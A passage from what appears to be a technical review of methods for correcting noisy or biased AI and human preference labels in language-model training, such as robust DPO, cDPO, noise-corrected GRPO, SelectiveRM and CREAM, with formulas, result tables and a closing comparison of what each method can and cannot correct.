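where $v$ measures how flexible the policy is and $\nu$ is the rate at which the annotator and people disagree. Training on human labels alone would give a term of $\sqrt{v/n}$. With 4% disagreement, 500 human labels therefore count in the second term as 12,500 would without AI labels. With 40% disagreement they count as only 1,250. The proof assumes that the policy can represent the true rewards and that the human comparisons are independent of each other.

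### Results with flipped labels and a weak annotator

In three tests, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random and restored the original labels for 20% of the pairs. In a fourth, they used Qwen3-1.7B as the annotator and Qwen3-30B in place of people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The table shows win rates in percent, against the starting model for film reviews and against a response from the dataset for the other tasks.

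| Task | Source of errors | DPO on mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Random flips | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries | Random flips | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue | Random flips | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue | Weak annotator | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

DDPO closed 77–92% of the gap between training on mixed labels and training on correct labels when the errors were random, but only 60% when they came from an AI annotator. The paper calls the random label flips "bias", although they don't depend on any feature such as length. Only the AI-annotator test used realistic errors, and in that test the same model supplied the "human" labels and judged the results.

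Comparing DDPO with DPO trained only on the 20% of pairs with human labels would be more informative than comparing it with DPO trained on the mixed labels. At a flip rate of 40%, one correct label on a close pair gives about as much information as 25 AI labels, so the 80% of pairs with only AI labels add about as much as correct labels on another 3% of the data. Much of DDPO's advantage may come from giving enough weight to the human labels.

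Xia and colleagues also developed debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), which doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. It maximises the estimated probability that people prefer the policy's responses to those of the reference policy, after subtracting the AI annotator's bias measured on the human-labelled pairs. In theory, errors in the annotator's preferences and errors in the weights affect DIPO only through their product, so two errors of 10% contribute about 1%. When there are far more AI labels than human ones, DIPO's estimate of this probability has the lowest large-sample variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve.

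In experiments, DIPO beat its uncorrected counterpart in all seven settings, but in four of them it lost to Sampled IPO, a simpler method that trains on a fixed set of responses and does not correct for bias. DIPO also has to generate responses throughout training, and the researchers limited it to one pass through the data to save computation.

Both methods can correct a consistent preference for length or style if it appears in the audited pairs. Errors in rare categories are harder to correct. The questions about former capitals that distorted Llama's behaviour made up 1.6% of its training set, so a random audit of 500 examples would contain about eight of them. An audit also becomes outdated as the policy's responses change.

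### Correcting DPO for a known flip rate

If developers know how often labels flip, they can correct the loss without knowing which labels are wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan published such a method, robust DPO, in 2024. Let $\ell(z)$ be the DPO loss under the recorded label and $\ell(-z)$ the loss with the label swapped. Robust DPO chooses numbers $a$ and $b$ so that $a\,\ell(z) + b\,\ell(-z)$ equals, on average, the loss under the true label.

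With a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the recorded label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The true loss must have a total weight of 1 and the wrong loss a total weight of 0:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\, b = 1, \qquad \varepsilon\, a + (1-\varepsilon)\, b = 0$$

Solving these equations gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

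At a flip rate of 20%, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the swapped label a weight of −0.33.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing instead. It treats each label as probably right:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)$$

The two formulas differ only in a sign and a divisor, but they have opposite effects. If $m$ is the policy's margin in favour of the response labelled as preferred, the strength with which each loss pushes that margin up is

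$$\text{DPO: } \sigma(-m), \qquad \text{cDPO: } \sigma(-m) - \varepsilon, \qquad \text{robust DPO: } \sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With a flip rate of 20% and a margin of 2, DPO increases the margin with a strength of 0.12 and robust DPO with a strength of 0.45, while cDPO reduces it with a strength of 0.08. Robust DPO relies on similar pairs with opposite labels to cancel each other's errors. If a pair resembles no other, robust DPO keeps increasing its margin without limit, even if the label is wrong. At this flip rate, cDPO stops increasing the margin at 1.39, which limits how thoroughly the policy can memorise any one label.

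cDPO further shrinks preferences that flipped labels have already shrunk. If people always prefer one kind of response and 20% of labels flip, then given enough similar pairs, DPO settles at a margin of 1.39 and cDPO at 0.75. Neither method changes which response ranks higher. Robust DPO removes the shrinkage but makes training noisier. In reported experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data, it handled flipped labels better than plain DPO and label smoothing did.

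### Division by nearly zero

Robust DPO becomes unstable as the flip rate approaches 50%. The weights on the recorded and swapped labels are 3 and −2 at a flip rate of 40%, 25.5 and −24.5 at 49%, and undefined at 50%. Near 50%, the correct signal is a small difference between two large terms, so chance imbalances in the data can overwhelm it. Chowdhury and colleagues' upper bound on the policy's shortfall grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate.

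Errors in the estimated rate also matter more near 50%. If the true rate is 45% and developers estimate 48%, they divide by 0.04 instead of 0.10. An estimate of 51% would make the divisor negative and train the policy towards the worse responses.

An average flip rate can make systematic bias worse. The annotator in an earlier example errs on 10% of pairs when the longer response is better and on 60% when the shorter one is better, an average of 35%. Where the shorter response is better, the annotator's labels are right 40% of the time. Robust DPO with a rate of 35% turns this into an effective

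$$\frac{0.40 - 0.35}{1 - 0.70} \approx 17\%$$

so training would favour the longer, worse response more strongly than before. Separate rates for the two kinds of pair would fix the problem, but estimating them requires an audit that reveals the bias.

### Correcting verdicts in GRPO

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, apply the same idea to graders that accept or reject answers. With a false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and a false-negative rate $\rho^-$, they replace the grader's verdict $\tilde r$ of 0 or 1 with

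$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

The denominator is the quantity $J$ from the experiments with correctness rewards, and it equals $1-2\varepsilon$ when both error rates are $\varepsilon$. One of their reward models accepted 21.6% of wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of correct ones. With those rates, the corrected reward is 1.70 for an accepted answer and −0.47 for a rejected one. Correct answers then receive 1 on average and wrong answers 0, as they would from a perfect grader.

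GRPO's normalisation cancels this correction, because shifting and rescaling all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also change the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. They estimate the standard deviation of the true rewards by removing the variance that flipped verdicts add. For Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, correcting the rewards is enough.

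The researchers estimated the reward model's error rates on a fifth of the training set. They made half of the correct answers there wrong, by changing numbers or adding bugs to code, and counted the model's mistakes. The table shows the percentage of problems that policies solved after training with Dr. GRPO.

| Task | Policy | Reward model | No correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5 | 59.2 |
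| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| APPS (programming) | Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| APPS | Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 8.6 | 8.7 |

The largest gains were 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 points in programming, but they may not come from offsetting noise in the rewards. When every prompt has the same pair of error rates, the correction in Dr. GRPO multiplies all the advantages by the same number, $1/J$ (1.70 for AceMath-7B-RM). Developers could get the same update by multiplying the KL penalty by $J$ and the learning rate by $1/J$. In an experiment with artificial noise, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with correction and 65.7% with perfect rewards and no correction, so larger updates may help this policy for reasons unrelated to noise. A control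 run with the same rescaling and perfect rewards would test this.

The runs with ordinary GRPO also show how much results can vary. By the paper's argument, correcting the rewards without changing the divisor leaves the advantages the same, so it should have no effect. But with one reward model, Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.5% without the correction, 72.8% with it, and 79.1% with the complete method, which includes the new divisor. The 3.7-point difference between the first two scores presumably reflects chance or details of the software, and most of the gains in the table are of similar size or smaller.

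Correction recovers only part of the lost accuracy when error rates are near the limit. When the researchers set the error rates to 40% and 50%, which makes $J$ 0.1, correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 48.4% to 56.3%, compared with the 74.3% it reached with perfect rewards. By their formula, estimating such a small $J$ to within 10% with 95% confidence could require about 88,000 correct answers and as many wrong ones. The spoiled answers may also be easier to recognise than a policy's natural mistakes, which would make the estimated false-positive rate too low.

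### Weights from doubtful answers

When developers don't know the error rate, they can look for signs that a particular pair is unreliable. In *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for these signs in the answers instead of the label. They reason that a model learns little from a comparison between two unreliable answers, even if the annotator is confident in its choice.

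Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique for building sets of answers that contain a correct one with a chosen probability. A language model answers the same question several times. An answer gets a low strangeness score if the model gives it often or if it resembles the most frequent answer. The researchers then use 100 calibration examples to find the cut-off at which the set of accepted answers should include a correct one 80% of the time, and another cut-off for 50%. A pair's weight in the DPO loss depends on which of the two sets its answers belong to. If they belong to different sets, the weight is the average of the two values.

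This guarantee covers the set as a whole, so individual answers in it can still be wrong. The paper also treats being in a higher-coverage set as a sign of reliability, although raising the coverage admits more unusual answers.

Chen and colleagues tested three policies on three datasets, with labels from GPT-4 and the AlpacaFarm annotators. GPT-4o then scored the trained policies' answers from 0 to 100. The weights raised the average score by 0.5 to 1.6 points over plain DPO, and by 0.3 to 1.5 points when the researchers used them to train a reward model for PPO. In direct comparisons, GPT-4o chose the weighted policy's summary over the DPO policy's 56–64% of the time. The main drawback is having to generate several answers to every prompt.

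For comparison, the researchers weighted each preference by the annotator's stated confidence in it. The resulting policy did worse than plain DPO. Stated confidence was a poor guide to reliability here, though the test used only one policy and one dataset.

### Margin filters and Dr. DPO

A simpler approach is to drop every pair for which a reward model gives the two responses similar scores. If annotators mostly make mistakes on close pairs, this removes a larger share of the wrong labels than of the right ones. It also discards data, including the fine distinctions that a policy may most need to learn. Filtering by the policy's own margins has the further drawback of keeping mainly pairs that the policy already ranks in the labelled order.

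Dr. DPO, which Junkang Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, lowers the weight of doubtful pairs instead of deleting them. It replaces the average DPO loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.DPO}} = -\beta' \log\, \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\ell(z)/\beta'}\right]$$

A pair with margin $m$ then has a weight proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$ in the gradient, where $\beta'$ controls how sharply the weight falls and very large values give plain DPO. With $\beta' = 1$, a pair with a margin of 2 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with a margin of −2. DPO alone gives the second pair 7.4 times the weight of the first, so the two effects cancel and the pairs are weighted equally. Training concentrates on pairs whose margins are near zero, and a label that the policy strongly contradicts has little effect.

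If the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, all margins are zero at first, so the weights are equal and give no protection against wrong labels. They become useful once the policy has learned the general pattern from other pairs. Wu and colleagues reported improvements over DPO with and without added label flips. The method needs no extra model and adds only one setting, but it also gives less weight to correct labels when the policy wrongly favours the other response.

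### Errors that come with confidence

None of these signals can reveal errors the annotator makes confidently. If an annotator is 99% sure that carbon dioxide is the third most common gas in the atmosphere, a filter based on its confidence keeps the wrong label and may give it one of the largest weights. If the policy repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, conformal feedback alignment treats the answer as reliable.

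Filtering can even concentrate a bias in the labels that remain. Suppose a reward model adds 3 points to the longer response in each pair, and developers drop pairs whose scores differ by less than 1 point. In one pair, the longer response is worse by 0.5 points, so the model scores it 2.5 points higher and the wrong label stays. In another pair, the shorter response is better by 3.5 points, so the model scores it only 0.5 points higher and the filter discards a correct label.

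Finding such errors requires evidence from outside the annotator and the policy, such as human verdicts or an answer key. A different annotator can help only if it doesn't share the mistake. The majority vote of five annotators, which rejected most of the former capitals, shows how often annotators share mistakes.

### Comparing labels on similar texts

Pan and colleagues look for labels that disagree with those on similar responses. Their method, SelectiveRM, trains a reward model with optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. One collection contains the labelled responses, and the other contains the same responses with the reward model's predictions. Matching labelled response $i$ to prediction $j$ costs

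$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are lists of numbers that represent the two texts, $r_i$ is the label and $\hat r_j$ is the predicted reward. A match is cheap if the texts are similar and the label fits the prediction.

Ordinary optimal transport has to match all the data, including wrong labels. SelectiveRM matches only the fraction $\kappa$ that is easiest to match, and trains on that. If four of five responses with nearly the same meaning are labelled "good", the reward model will probably predict "good" for all five. A "bad" label on the fifth is then hard to match, so SelectiveRM can leave it out. The best $\kappa$ is close to one minus the noise rate, so developers still need a rough estimate of that rate.

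The researchers flipped training labels in three datasets and measured the mean squared error of the predicted rewards against the original labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

The method clearly improves on ordinary training but only slightly beats the best alternative. Most of the gain came from leaving labels out. On PKU-SafeRLHF, partial matching without comparing texts reached 0.062, while full matching with the text comparison reached 0.072.

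Pan and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies with GRPO, and used DeepSeek-V3 to score the responses for safety. Replacing the ordinary reward model with SelectiveRM raised Qwen2.5-7B's safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another test, FFT. LLaMA2-7B's scores rose by 0.012 to 0.036 across three tests.

Matching takes more computation than ordinary training, since a batch of 512 responses has 262,144 possible matches. The method also depends on wrong labels differing from the labels on similar responses, and the researchers acknowledge that it may fail when errors follow a regular pattern. If an annotator overrates every long answer, the labels on similar long answers will agree. SelectiveRM would then keep the biased labels and might discard a rare correct one.

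### Agreement between versions of a model

In self-rewarding training, a language model writes responses, ranks them and trains on its own rankings, so it can learn a mistake in one round and repeat it in the next. CREAM (consistency-regularised self-rewarding language models), which Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks these rankings against the model's previous version.

Both versions rank the same responses. If they rank five responses and disagree on two of the ten possible pairs, a standard measure of agreement, Kendall's $\tau$, is $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$. CREAM converts this to a consistency of $C = (\tau+1)/2 = 0.8$, averages $C$ over prompts and trains on

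$$C\,\ell(z) + (1-C)\,\ell(-z)$$

This is the cDPO loss with $\varepsilon = 1 - C$, so CREAM estimates the amount of label smoothing from the model's own inconsistency. Wang and colleagues reported that CREAM outperformed ordinary self-rewarding training. It adds little computation, because the previous version of the model only has to score existing responses.

CREAM weakens the training signal when rankings are unstable, but it does not reverse any label. It is least effective against errors that both versions of the model share, which matter most in repeated self-training. If both versions prefer padded answers, for example, their rankings largely agree and CREAM trains on that preference at almost full strength.

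### Relabelling solution steps

Xie and colleagues go further by replacing labels during training. Their method starts with hard Monte Carlo labels based on eight continuations per step. An AI judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then checks the successful continuations, and any that explicitly correct the step no longer count as successes. In the earlier example about pens, the three continuations that recalculated the cost as $12 would count as failures, and the label of the false first step would change from 1 to 0.

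Some correct steps get a label of 0 because all their continuations fail later, and the judge can't identify these steps. To correct their labels, the researchers train a process reward model on the filtered labels and use it to score every training step. If the score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and they train the model again. They run three rounds, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For example, a step with a label of 0 and a score of 0.85 would get a label of 0.85 in the first round.

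The table shows the effect on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 128,000 solutions. The last column gives the share of problems solved when the model picked one of eight solutions.

| Training labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench | First errors found (Omni-MATH) | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels | 30.4 | 12.9% | 71.5% |
| After the AI judge's filter | 44.3 | 20.8% | 74.7% |
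| After filtering and relabelling | 57.4 | 32.9% | 75.9% |

The average F1 rose by 27 points, with about half of the gain from each stage. In one solution that treated 481 as prime (it is 13 × 37), the score of the false step fell from 88.9 to 35.8 out of 100. But the final model still missed two-thirds of the first errors in the hardest problems, and it was barely better at choosing answers than a simple majority vote, which got 75.8%. Xie and colleagues didn't use the model as a reward in reinforcement learning, so its resistance to padding and other exploits is unknown.

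The filter requires an AI judge to read up to eight continuations for each of about a million steps, and it may miss continuations that use the right number without mentioning the mistake. Relabelling requires three further rounds of training. It works when most labels are right and the reward model learns the general pattern before it memorises the exceptions. If the model shares an error with the labels, its score agrees with the wrong label and the error remains. If the model is confidently wrong about a correct label, relabelling adds a new error.

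### What each method can correct

The results below come from different models, tasks and kinds of noise, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Information needed | Baseline and result | Main cost | Errors it can correct or reduce | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | Human labels for a representative sample | DPO on mixed labels, 72.3%; DDPO, 79.1% (weak annotator) | Human labelling | Random errors and biases visible in the sample | Biases on prompts missing from the sample |
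| DIPO | The same sample | IPO on mixed labels, 77.6%; DIPO, 79.0% (two AI annotators) | Human labelling; new responses during training | The same as DDPO | The same as DDPO |
| Robust DPO | Accurate flip rate | Better than DPO on flipped labels, according to its authors | Estimating the rate; noisier training | Random flips well below 50% | Errors that follow length, topic or style |
| cDPO | Rough flip rate | Keeps DPO's ranking with smaller margins | Weaker preferences | Overconfidence in single labels | The direction of any wrong label |
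| Noise-corrected GRPO | False-positive and false-negative rates | Gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming | A fifth of the data for calibration | Weakening of rewards by random errors | Errors that follow a pattern |
| Conformal feedback alignment | Repeated answers; 100 calibration examples | Gains of 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 100 over DPO or PPO | Extra sampling | Influence of unusual answers | Wrong labels on typical answers |
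| Margin filtering | Score gaps | Depends on the filter and dataset | Lost data | Errors on close pairs | Confident errors |
| Dr. DPO | The policy's margins | Better than DPO, according to its authors | One more setting | Flips that contradict a learned pattern | Errors that the policy shares |
| SelectiveRM | Text representations; rough noise rate | Squared error of 0.083 reduced to 0.063 on HelpSteer | Matching within each batch | Isolated errors among similar responses | Errors shared by similar responses |
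| CREAM | The model's previous version | Better than ordinary self-rewarding, according to its authors | A second scoring of each response | Overconfidence in unstable rankings | Stable errors |
| Noise-aware PRM training | AI judge; the reward model's scores | Average F1 of 30.4 raised to 57.4 | Reading continuations; repeated training | Credit for steps that a continuation later corrects; some wrongly rejected steps | Errors that the reward model shares |
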